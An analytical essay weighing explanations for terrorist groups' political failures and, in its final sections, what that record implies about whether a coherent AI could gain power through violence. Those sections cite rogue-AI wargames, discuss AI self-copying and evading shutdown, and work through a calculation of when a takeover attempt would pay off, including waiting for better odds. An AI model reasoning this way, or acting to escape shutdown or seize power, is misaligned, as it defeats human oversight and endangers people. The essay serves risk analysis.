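The comparison supports this conclusion less well in one respect, because states at war often demand surrender or territory that the other side considers part of its homeland, and people will endure a great deal to refuse. Some terrorist groups want a foreign government to leave a place it cares about much less, as Hezbollah did in Lebanon. Punishment might work better against such a government, but few of Pape's cases test this. The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya do not test it either, because they measure rebel activity in villages,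 not whether a distant government changed its policy.

The evidence from states therefore suggests that a good part of terrorist groups' poor record is due to the tactic rather than to the groups themselves, mostly because hurting civilians adds little to even a strong actor's chances of winning a large demand. Only the Vietnamese evidence clearly shows that it can reduce those chances, and the shelling in Chechnya is a reason to doubt that it always reduces them.

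## Whether the wish to belong explains how groups act and fail

States that bomb cities usually want the concessions they demand. If Abrahms is right that terrorists mainly want each other's company, terrorist groups may care much less about winning concessions, so their failures would be weaker evidence about what violence can achieve. Critics have challenged the theory, and Abrahms later changed his emphasis.

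### The 2009 exchange

In 2009 *International Security*, which had published Abrahms's article, printed an exchange between him and five critics: Erica Chenoweth, Nicholas Miller, Elizabeth McClellan, Hillel Frisch and Paul Staniland. In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) welcomed his challenge to accounts of terrorists as rational political actors, but thought he had rejected the strategic model without enough evidence or qualification. They argued that a strategic account can explain all seven of his puzzles if researchers look at politics inside the group, especially the relationship between leaders and the people whose support they need.

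Competition for supporters may help explain why groups with the same aim fight each other. Jacob Shapiro, in a review for Forest's *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (2012), describes a study of Palestinian opinion by Jaeger and colleagues. When a secular group such as Fatah carried out a successful attack, it won supporters from other secular groups but not from Islamist ones. Islamist groups likewise won supporters from each other but not from secular groups. A group's closest competitors are therefore the groups whose politics most resemble its own.

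Shapiro also describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita that may help explain why groups do not save terrorism for a last resort. In the model, terrorism is a better choice than open rebellion only when few people will join the rebels. A small movement might therefore start with terrorism and turn to guerrilla war as it grows.

Anonymous attacks are harder to explain as a bid for support, because a group cannot impress people with an attack nobody knows it carried out. Defenders of the strategic model also risk stretching it until no evidence could count against it. A leader who wrecks a settlement to stay ahead of a rival is acting strategically, but is not pursuing the group's stated aim. Chenoweth and colleagues therefore make a better case that terrorists act strategically than that they do so mainly to achieve political results.

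The two sides differ most clearly on whom leaders have to please. When outside supporters turn against violence, it should fall if leaders depend on those supporters, but continue if leaders depend on members who want to stay together.

In *Lumpers versus Splitters*, a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, Abrahms still wrote that social motives may explain the behaviour of both leaders and ordinary members better than political ones, but he also argued that leaders overestimate what terrorism can achieve. But in a 2012 article for the same special issue as Shapiro's review, he and Karolina Lula called theories of apolitical motives "problematic", because many studies indicate that aggrieved groups choose tactics to promote their political agendas.

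### How people join and what they want

Much of the evidence for the belonging account shows that people join terrorist groups through friends and relatives. A secret group has good reason to recruit this way whatever its members want, because a stranger could be an informer. Even a group whose members were all devoted to its politics would probably recruit most of them through existing members.

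The evidence also lacks a comparison with people who stayed peaceful. Research on education shows how such a comparison can change the conclusion. Shapiro cites a 2011 study by Lee of Bengali activists in the movement for independence from British rule. Those involved in violence were better educated than the general population and had higher-status jobs, but they were less educated and less wealthy than the nonviolent activists. A researcher who compared them only with the general population might have concluded that education draws people towards violence. In *Terrorism and Social Movements*, Beck and Schoon argue for bringing research on terrorism into the wider study of social movements, which would make comparisons like Lee's easier.

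Armies also show that close bonds among members need not be the reason an organization fights. Karunasena (2026), in *Understanding Terrorism*, uses interviews and testimony from current and former members of Islamic State, al-Qaida and al-Shabaab to argue that personal experiences such as humiliation combine with close bonds and shared norms to make terrorism seem legitimate. Part of the study's framework comes from research on the British Army, whose cohesive units also have lasting friendships and strong feelings of loyalty and belonging, but this doesn't imply that Britain goes to war to keep its soldiers together.

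Karunasena also chose three groups notorious for attacking civilians, so the study cannot show whether their members are closer to each other than soldiers are, or than militants who spare civilians are.

Some groups create close bonds on purpose. Scott Atran's 2003 review, quoted in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, describes how trainers of Palestinian suicide attackers cultivated in small cells of recruits a mutual commitment to die. The recruits' loyalty to each other helped the organisers carry out attacks, but it is weak evidence of what the organisers wanted.

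Pay does not seem to explain membership either. The essay cites a RAND study of the financial accounts of al-Qaida in Iraq. The study found that members gave up at least half of their lifetime income, even counting the group's payments to the families of dead and imprisoned members. Something else must have made up for the loss, but it could have been belief in the cause just as easily as friendship.

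### Whether leaders want what members want

Even if most members join for companionship, their leaders may want political results. Abrahms and Lula argue that a theory of terrorism must begin with the leadership, because organised groups have carried out most terrorist attacks. This differs considerably from the 2008 article, which relied heavily on evidence about why ordinary people join.

Members' motives could still affect a group's decisions if its leaders feared that peace would drive members away. A study of Colombia by Mauricio Florez-Morris, which *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* also cites, gives a reason to doubt that this fear always prevents a settlement. He asked why some guerrillas in three movements had stayed until their whole group demobilised. Their reasons included social and practical needs, shared beliefs and the feeling of importance that membership gave them. Living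 underground had also left them with few alternatives.

M-19, one of the three movements, made peace with the Colombian government, so its members' attachment to the group evidently did not prevent a settlement. But members who demobilise together can keep their friends, while someone who deserts alone will probably lose them. The case is therefore compatible with a weaker form of the belonging account, in which members resist being separated more than they resist peace.

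The answer may differ from group to group. *Balancing Act* (2024), a study of militant groups that have to choose between logistical needs and ideology, finds that many of them weigh both strategic and psychological considerations but ultimately favor one. An average across groups, or a theory built on a few famous cases, could hide differences in which one they favor.

### Failing to achieve aims that may not be sincere

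The belonging account also creates a problem for Abrahms's own evidence that terrorism fails. Abrahms (2006) measured failure against the groups' policy objectives. This measures the tactic well only if the groups were seriously trying to achieve those objectives. Two years later, Abrahms argued that groups keep changing their platforms and that most members care more about solidarity than politics. He cited al-Qaida members who complained that the group's political objectives "shift with the wind".

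The two papers can be partly reconciled. Abrahms can assume for the sake of argument that the stated aims are sincere, show that terrorism seldom achieves them, and conclude that people who keep using it must want something else. But if he accepts that conclusion, he can no longer use the low success rate to measure what terrorism would achieve for people who did want political results.

This matters a great deal for his most striking result, which is that groups attacking mostly civilians achieved none of their 28 aims. Suppose terrorism gives a determined group a 20 percent chance of achieving each aim, independently of the others. If the groups had seriously pursued all 28, the chance of no successes would be only about 0.2 percent, so the result would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If they had seriously pursued only seven, the chance would be 21 percent, and the result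 would be weak evidence.

This objection weakens the count more than his explanation for the failures. That explanation concerns how people in the target country respond to attacks, and they may respond the same way whatever the attackers privately want. The hostage experiment, for example, used an imaginary group, so no real group's motives could have affected the result. The evidence from state bombing does not depend on terrorists' sincerity either.

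### Leaders who expect to win

Abrahms and Lula's alternative is that terrorist leaders do want political results but overestimate their chances. They propose that leaders learn the wrong lesson from successful guerrilla campaigns:

1. A guerrilla movement wins a well-known victory over a much stronger state.
2. Other leaders take it as a model, because people tend to choose historical analogies that are memorable over ones that closely match their own situation.
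3. They overlook the fact that the movement won by attacking soldiers.
4. They attack civilians and expect a similar result.

Abrahms and Lula do not think terrorists are irrational when they mistake guerrilla victories for evidence that terrorism works. Political leaders of every kind rely on analogies, and several American presidents justified military action by recalling that appeasing Hitler at Munich had failed. Scholars can make the same mistake about guerrilla victories.

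Terrorist leaders' statements fit the theory. Abrahms reports in his essay for Cato Unbound that bin Laden justified the September 11 attacks by pointing to the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia. Hamas leaders cited Israel's 2000 retreat from Lebanon as their main strategic reason for bombing buses in Jerusalem. In each case, the withdrawing power had been losing soldiers.

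But public statements are imperfect evidence of belief, because a leader who only wanted to keep members enthusiastic would cite the same victories. Abrahms and Lula also point out that the number of terrorist groups rose from 10 to 55 in the decade after 1968, following a series of successful anticolonial wars. The timing is consistent with those successes having encouraged new groups, but many other things could have contributed to the rise.

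A warning against terrorism was also easy to find. Che Guevara, one of the best-known guerrilla leaders, wrote in his manual *Guerrilla Warfare* that terrorism can "turn a people against a revolutionary movement". Leaders who admired him and still attacked civilians had either missed this advice or rejected it. Abrahms had also argued in 2008 that a mistaken belief in terrorism's effectiveness was unlikely to last for decades. The objection is weaker for new groups, which can repeat the mistakes of older ones.

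Over-optimism could be common among terrorists even if it is rare among people with similar grievances. Suppose 1,000 leaders are considering terrorism, which has a 5 percent chance of success, and each would try it only if they thought the chance was at least 10 percent. Of these leaders, 850 estimate the chance correctly, 100 think it is zero and 50 think it is 15 percent. The average estimate is right, but only the 50 who are too optimistic start a campaign.

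This explanation makes the poor record more informative than the belonging account does. Leaders who expected to win were presumably trying to, so their failures were failures of real attempts. But people who overrate terrorism may also overrate their cause's chances and take up struggles they would have lost with any tactic, which would add to the selection effect.

### Terrorism on behalf of supporters

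Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, propose that fighters can be motivated by rewards from a wider community while that community gains politically from their attacks. Their model has three players, who want different policies:

- The government wants to keep the present policy.
- The supporters want a moderate change. They provide money, shelter, secrecy or social status, but do not fight.
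- The terrorist group wants a much larger change.

In each round, the government sets a policy, the supporters decide how much help to give, and the group decides whether to attack. An attack harms the government and the group, and often the supporters too. But it also earns the group rewards from its supporters and a chance, perhaps a tiny one, of taking power and setting policy permanently. If the group does not take power, the government's policy stands and another round begins.

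Coe and colleagues assume that the group's chances are too poor for it to attack without support. Its supporters can therefore threaten to fund a round of violence whenever the government withholds a concession they expect. The threat works under three conditions. The support must be enough to make the group attack. The supporters must gain more from getting the concession restored than they lose by paying for the violence and living through it. And the government must lose more by withholding the concession than it saves.

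For a government that refuses to concede anything, the last condition is:

c + p(v − x) / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − p)x

Here c is the government's loss from the attack, p is the group's chance of taking power, v is the policy the group would impose and x is the expected concession. The government's preferred policy is 0. Each round counts for a fraction δ of the round before it. The left side is what the government loses by refusing, and the right side is what it can expect to save by keeping its own policy for one round.

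Suppose the group wants a policy of 1 and the supporters want 0.3, which is also the concession they expect. The group has a 1 percent chance of taking power, the attack does 0.25 of harm to the government, and δ is 0.9. If the government refuses, it loses 0.25 from the attack and 0.07 from the risk of losing power, a total of 0.32. Refusing saves it just under 0.30, so it does better to concede.

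The supporters' threat is also credible. If they lose 2 units by funding and enduring the violence, they can still expect to gain about 2.6 units over the following rounds from the restored concession.

These supporters prefer the government's policy to the group's, since 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 1. They back the group because it will almost certainly not take power. Coe and colleagues show that an extreme group can even be more useful to moderate supporters than a moderate one, because it needs less encouragement to fight and the government is more afraid of it winning.

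The campaign in this example failed by the group's own aim, because the group wanted a policy of 1 and got 0.3. But its supporters got everything they wanted. Counts of terrorist groups' successes would leave out this gain or include it as a partial success at best.

The model is also compatible with fighters joining out of a wish to belong. Coe and colleagues compare terrorists to soldiers, who may enlist for pay, status and camaraderie while their government decides what the war is for. Fighters' motives would then explain who joins, but not why the campaign exists.

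This account describes what could happen under demanding assumptions. In the basic version, everyone knows what everyone else wants, so the government concedes in time and no attacks take place. Attacks occur only in a version with uncertainty. The same conditions also allow an outcome in which nobody expects a concession and the government never makes one. The model also treats the supporters as a single decision-maker, although each of them would rather leave the burden to others.

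### Hamas and its supporters

Coe and colleagues test the model on Hamas and the Provisional IRA, both of which researchers usually count as failures. They use opinion polls to find out what each group's community wanted, and treat approval of violence as a rough measure of support for the group.

Most Palestinians wanted much less than Hamas did. In an October 2003 poll, 76 percent preferred either two states or a single state that both peoples agreed to, while 21 percent preferred Palestinian rule over both peoples. Israel's main concessions, in the peace agreements of the 1990s and the withdrawal from the Gaza Strip in 2005, were much closer to the majority's wishes than to those of Hamas. Support for violence was lower in the periods when Israel was making concessions:

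| Period | Palestinians who supported attacks on Israeli civilians (average) | Israelis killed per year (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Peace process, September 1993 to July 2000 | 29% | 43 |
| Second intifada, August 2000 to January 2005 | 53% | 190 |
| Gaza withdrawal, February to December 2005 | 41% | 51 |

Many Palestinians also described a link between violence and concessions much like the one in the model. In polls from 2001 to 2006, about two-thirds believed that armed confrontation had won rights that negotiations could not. In September 2005, 57 percent named Palestinian attacks as the most important factor in Israel's decision to leave Gaza. Throughout that year, 60 to 70 percent opposed further attacks from Gaza once the withdrawal was complete, and most expected Israel to send its forces back if the rocket fire continued.

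These polls are good evidence of why people might support terrorism while wanting a moderate settlement, but weaker evidence that terrorism caused the concessions. People can be wrong about why a government acted, and Israel had agreed to leave Gaza and Jericho before the bombings of April 1994. The table covers only three periods, and a ceasefire could have reduced both the violence and people's support for it. Hamas also won the Palestinian election of January 2006, soon after the Gaza withdrawal, so it does not seem to have been losing its base.

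### The IRA and its supporters

The Provisional IRA wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and unite with the Republic of Ireland. Its main supporters were Northern Irish Catholics, about half of whom also wanted eventual unification. But fewer than a quarter of these Catholics opposed Northern Ireland staying in the United Kingdom for as long as most of its people wished.

When a survey asked Catholics which parts of a peace agreement were essential, 46 percent chose British withdrawal, fewer than chose a bill of rights (78 percent), police reform (70 percent) or returning the army to its barracks (61 percent). The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 provided for equal rights, police reform and a local government, but kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless majorities on both sides of the border voted for unification. Almost all Catholics who voted in the referendum supported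 it.

Irish republican paramilitaries killed about 60 people a year from the late 1970s to 1993, and fewer than ten a year from 1999 on. Coe and colleagues attribute the drop to a settlement that satisfied supporters without meeting the IRA's main demand.

However, the IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, four years before the agreement, so its concessions cannot by themselves have started the decline in violence. The IRA may have stopped because it expected concessions, or because it had concluded that it could not win.

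The evidence of falling support is also thin, because it comes from two different questions asked 20 years apart. In 1978, 46 percent of Catholics agreed that IRA members were basically patriots and idealists. In 1998, about a quarter expressed any sympathy with the reasons for republican violence.

In both cases, there was less violence when the surrounding community was less willing to support it. This somewhat supports the view that leaders answer to outside supporters, and it is harder to explain if groups fight mainly to keep their members together. But neither case shows what would have happened if the community had relied on peaceful protest or negotiation alone. The supporters may have made gains that counts of terrorist groups miss, but still have done worse than they would have without terrorism.

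### Evidence that could separate the motives

People who want company and people who want political change often behave in the same way. Both join through friends, both protect the group, and both may say that they believe in its cause. Researchers can learn more from situations in which the two motives lead to different choices:

| Situation | If company matters more | If politics matters more |
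|---|---|---|
| The government offers to meet the main demand if the group separates its members | Members resist | Members accept |
| The government offers few concessions but lets members stay together in a peaceful organisation | Members accept | Members resist |
| A member's friends leave to join a peaceful movement with the same aim | The member follows them | The member goes only if the movement seems more likely to succeed |
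| The police arrest all of a member's friends | The member drifts away | The member looks for another group with the same aim |

Even these situations allow other explanations. Members might reject a generous settlement because they do not trust the government to honour it, and someone whose friends are in prison might leave the group out of fear. Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing similar offers that differ mainly in whether members can stay together, and the second by comparing people whose friends went to prison with people whose friends moved away peacefully.

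Researchers could also interview activists before any of them turned to violence, then follow them all to see who did. The activists would have less chance to reinterpret their motives afterwards, and the study would include peaceful activists from the start. If the belonging account is right, those who turned to violence should have been lonelier, or more attached to militant friends, than equally committed activists who stayed peaceful.

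Such a study would still mostly concern ordinary members. Leaders' private letters and meeting minutes would be better evidence of why groups attack civilians or refuse to make peace, especially if they record what leaders expected beforehand. A leader who believed that an attack would force a withdrawal was over-optimistic. One who expected it to fail politically but ordered it to prevent a split in the group behaved much as Abrahms described in 2008.

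## What the record implies about a coherent and capable AI agent

Terrorist groups with deadly means have rarely gained power. How far their record applies to an AI with deadly means depends on why they failed. A coherent agent is one whose actions consistently serve one stable set of goals. If the groups failed because they lacked coherence or ability, their record is a poor guide to whether an AI that had both would gain power.

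Researchers on terrorism have seldom asked what this record implies about an AI agent. *Beyond Misuse* (2026) points out that their work on AI mostly concerns how violent groups misuse it and how it can help to stop them, so AI appears as a tool and not as the attacker.

Writers on AI risk do consider AI as the attacker. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists developing new weapons as one way that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, could gain power over people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that advanced AI will lead to weapons powerful enough to give a decisive advantage over every rival. Both arguments rest on what future AI may be able to do, not on how violence has worked in the past.

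Most people and groups have been too weak to take over the world, so their restraint is little evidence of how an agent capable of doing so would behave. This is a problem for an argument made by a sceptical commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), who claims that if powerful agents with different values had good reason to seize control violently, history would contain far more attempts.

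### What each explanation would carry over

Abrahms argues that attacks on civilians convince people that the attacker wants to destroy them. This explanation would partly apply to an AI because it concerns the victims' psychology. An AI might even fare worse than a human group. People know that militants often want land or political office, but they would have little idea what an AI wanted and might judge its aims almost entirely by the harm it did.

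Role-playing exercises give some idea of how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials.

The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but sought China's help against terrorists or a rogue AI. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action. The AI never communicated with them, so they had to guess its goals, and they wanted to understand better what might motivate such an agent.

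These exercises cannot show whether a government would give in to an AI, because the AI made no demands. A hostile reaction is also decisive only against an attacker that needs people to cooperate. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes another exercise, in which governments took a few months to shut down a rogue AI worldwide. By then it was hiding on other computers, and most of the players agreed that they had lost. They were judging an imaginary superintelligence, so the result is not evidence of what a real one could do, but it shows why public anger might not stop an opponent that did not need concessions.

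Very large threats may also work differently from ordinary terrorism. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that an AI able to kill most of humanity would be comparable to the superpowers in nuclear deterrence. In the four nuclear cases in Pape's study of bombing, the targets gave way, which offers some support for this. But the states making those threats also had armies, territory and diplomats, which an AI might lack. Deterring an attack is also easier than persuading a government to hand over power.

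An AI agent might not share the weakness of terrorist groups at all. A terrorist group has to recruit and train its members one by one, but Yoshua Bengio notes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI could copy itself onto any number of computers it had access to and combine what all the copies learned. It would still depend at first on computers and electricity that people control.

A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, doubts that any single rogue agent, human or AI, could take control of the world. The agent would have to outperform most people and most other AIs, which the commenter considers extremely unlikely because specialists have an advantage. Another commenter replies that even unspecialised AIs might eventually surpass the best human specialists. The history of terrorism cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how capable AI will become.

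Copies of one AI might also avoid some causes of poor control. They would have no reason to commit atrocities to win promotion, as junior militants sometimes do, and they might all want the same thing. But Shapiro's trade-off between secrecy and control could still apply. Copies hiding from the authorities would risk discovery whenever they communicated, but could end up working against each other if they stopped.

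The wish to belong, which Abrahms once considered terrorists' main motive, is the least likely to carry over to an AI, which has no obvious need for comrades. However, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI models acquire many humanlike motivations from the human writing used to train them. He gives the example of a model that is power-hungry by personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind wants to achieve. Such an AI might make the same kind of mistake as a group that values fighting for its own sake, and miss chances to gain power.

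### How much the record should change anyone's mind

The poor record of terrorist groups could mean that attacking civilians fails to win power for anyone, or that only weak actors fail, and they fail because they are weak. Suppose this record is 95 percent likely if the first hypothesis is true and 90 percent likely if the second is. The second figure is high because nearly all terrorist groups are weak, so most would fail under either hypothesis.

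Someone who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely should now give the first a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The record has moved them from 50 to 51 percent. Even hundreds of failed groups might do little to distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict those failures.

Evidence that the two hypotheses predict differently is worth much more. Fortna's comparison of rebels and Pape's study of bombing are evidence of this kind, because weakness alone would not predict either result. The table adds them to the calculation, with invented likelihoods:

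| Evidence | Likelihood if the tactic fails for anyone | Likelihood if only weak actors fail | Probability that the tactic fails for anyone, after adding this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist groups rarely succeed | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Rebels who bomb civilians do worse than equally strong rebels who don't | 60% | 30% | 68% |
| States gain little by bombing cities | 60% | 40% | 76% |

On these numbers, about 13 independent records like the first would move the odds as far as the single comparison at equal strength. The likelihoods in the second-to-last column are well above zero because other things could explain the results, such as undisciplined rebels or states that demanded too much. The calculation treats each piece of evidence as independent, so 76 percent is too high if Fortna and Pape made similar errors.

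None of this evidence covers an actor stronger than every state. Even if attacking civilians had failed for every human actor, we would need a further argument to conclude that it would fail for an AI that could defend itself, replace its losses and run an economy without human help.

The terrorist record is weak evidence about AI, but that is no reason to think a capable AI would succeed. Someone who thought an AI with deadly means had a 5 percent chance of gaining power, and then decided that terrorists' failures were irrelevant, should return to the estimate they had before considering those failures. If the failures had barely affected their estimate, it should stay near 5 percent. A higher estimate needs separate evidence, for example about whether an AI could keep its computers running while governments tried to shut them down.

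### When a coherent agent would attack

A coherent agent would also choose its opportunities differently from most terrorists. Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI attempts a takeover only if doing so is rational by its own standards and it can judge its chances reasonably well. It has to weigh its chance of success against how bad failure would be and the best peaceful alternative.

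Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 units, a failed one at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 30. It should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 30 percent. If it instead values failure at -50, because people would shut it down or retrain it, the chance must be above 53 percent. Terrorist groups have succeeded about one time in ten or less, and an AI with those odds would cooperate in both cases.

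If coherent agents attack only when their chances are good, their attacks should succeed more often than terrorists' attacks, even if violence is no more effective for them in any given situation. This selection effect works in the opposite direction from the one created by over-optimistic terrorist leaders. Long periods without an attack would also be weak evidence that an AI was harmless, since it might be waiting for better odds.

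Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on takeover being very easy. If it isn't, the AI's goals and any reluctance it has to lie or kill matter much more. A poor record for violent coercion should then discourage a rational AI from trying it, although the AI might seek power another way.

### Ability and motive

Amodei offers a different explanation for why mass violence is uncommon. He suggests that the ability to kill very large numbers of people and the wish to do so "may even be negatively correlated". People with the necessary skills usually have years of training, a good career and a lot to lose. He accepts exceptions such as Ted Kaczynski and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

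The finding that terrorists are often well educated seems to contradict the idea that skilled people rarely want to carry out attacks, but Amodei argues that it may be a selection effect. If an attack requires great skill, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, even if very few skilled people have the motive.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of a million are highly skilled, and only one of them wants to commit mass murder. Among the other 990,000, one in a thousand wants to, which makes 990 people. The motive is ten times as common among the less skilled, but as long as the crime requires great skill, the only person with both the motive and the ability is highly skilled. If technology made skill unnecessary, 991 people would have both. Amodei fears that AI could have this effect.

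*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that terrorist groups have rarely been as innovative as people assume, and that AI will probably strengthen them less than pessimists fear. Amodei concedes that many disturbed people may lack the patience for a long project even with an AI's help. He thinks attacks probably wouldn't happen as soon as they became widely possible, but that the risk adds up over millions of people and several years.

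The link between ability and motive may explain why attacks are rare, but it doesn't explain why they fail politically. The groups counted in studies of terrorist success had the motive, and many had enough ability to kill. Aum Shinrikyo had both and still achieved none of its political aims.

The link between ability and restraint may also be absent in an AI. A career, a family and the fear of prison may restrain a biologist, but an AI's abilities and goals come from its training, and nothing guarantees that more ability will bring more restraint. Even so, a dangerous AI would not necessarily succeed politically. Amodei worries most about small actors when he considers destruction, because a weak actor can destroy things that are hard to defend. He worries most about the strongest actors when he considers seizures of power, because these require enough strength to overcome everyone else.

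### Whether AI systems have consistent goals

So far the argument has assumed a coherent agent, and the evidence on whether AI systems are coherent is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) concluded that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have coherent values that grow stronger as the models get larger. Researchers can test this by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checking how well a single scale of values predicts its choices. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, the study used a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's value varies around an average. The probability of choosing A over B is

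P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A is worth 1 unit more than B on average and the two variances add to 1, the model should choose A about 84 percent of the time. Larger language models' choices fitted such a scale more closely.

That is good evidence of consistent answers, but an agent also has to act on its preferences. Carlsmith compares failing to do so to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. An AI could rank outcomes very consistently and still lose track of a plan that took months.

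Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this second kind of coherence by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a consistent fault, which they call bias. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time has a high variance. They split the total error into these two parts and measured the share due to variance:

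error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The models answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software and responded to questions about AI safety. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern.

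The effect of size was less clear. In one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. As these models grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

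A more capable model can have higher error-incoherence and still behave less erratically. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.08. Error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though the large model's variance is about a quarter of the small one's. The large model makes fewer systematic and random mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes is random.

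Random errors are also easier to correct. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter, which would bring the large model's error-incoherence back to 50 percent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging works on science questions, but they note that it is often impractical for an agent in the real world, which cannot undo its actions and try again. For instance, a group that breaks a ceasefire by mistake cannot offset that with the ceasefires it kept.

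Their study tested models from 2025 on tasks with clear right answers, so it is weak evidence about whether a newer model might consistently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. They warn that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, bias could come to dominate as the model improves. Amodei expects AI systems to become more coherent over long periods, because long tasks require it. He also rejects the idea that a dangerous AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, since an AI with a paranoid or violent personality could keep causing destruction without any plan to gain power. The political record of terrorism offers little reassurance about such an AI, because it could do great harm without seeking any political result.

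### How well teams of agents work together

An AI made up of many copies would be coherent only if the copies could work together. Recent tests suggest that this ability does not come automatically with individual skill. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent had only part of the information needed for a task. The researchers compared the team's success rate with that of a single agent that had all the information:

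coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

If one agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and a team succeeds 20 percent of the time, coordination has reduced the success rate by three-quarters. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 or more agents never succeeded. They collected some of the right information but could not combine it. On the easiest tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 still succeeded more than 40 percent of the time with 100 agents.

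Adding agents can also waste effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that when teams grew from 10 to 20 agents, efficiency per agent fell from 95.1 to 30.3 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6 to 18.4 percent for o3. Total output still generally rose for the more competent models. A rogue AI with enough computers might tolerate such waste, whereas a terrorist cell with six members could not.

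*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested language models on tasks in which teams had to gather resources, develop technology and build things together. The models scored about 6 percent overall at every level of difficulty, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

Researchers disagree about how easily developers can fix these problems. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found that pairs of agents did worse than a single agent on tasks that one agent could solve alone, but that simple changes to their instructions helped. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven systems on more than 200 tasks, which found that teamwork often brought little benefit and that fixing the problems required deeper changes. About 42 percent of the failures came from poorly specified tasks or roles, and 37 percent came from agents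 working at cross purposes.

How a team divides its work seems to matter a great deal. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams became more efficient when someone assigned the tasks in advance, but ran into conflicts and delays when the agents organised themselves. Low scores in unfamiliar games are therefore a poor guide to what a well-designed team can do, and newer models may close the gap. These agents also failed differently from terrorist groups, because they mostly had trouble sharing and combining information, whereas militants often have different goals from their leaders.

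### Checkable tasks and politics

AI systems have improved fastest on tasks whose results a computer or an expert can easily check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor et al. call these their first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

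Gaining political power is a very open-ended task. An agent that wanted a government to give in would have to predict how leaders, soldiers and voters would react, and nobody could tell it in advance whether it was right. It would also get little useful practice, because each crisis happens only once and the other side learns from it. Human leaders face the same difficulty. For example, despite years of planning, bin Laden misjudged how the United States would respond to the September 11 attacks.

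While AIs are better at mathematics and programming than at politics, their technical success is weak evidence that they could win a political struggle. An AI could become able to cause great harm well before it became good at turning that harm into power. The gap between technical and political skill may close, and an AI that already controlled enough machines and weapons might need less political skill.
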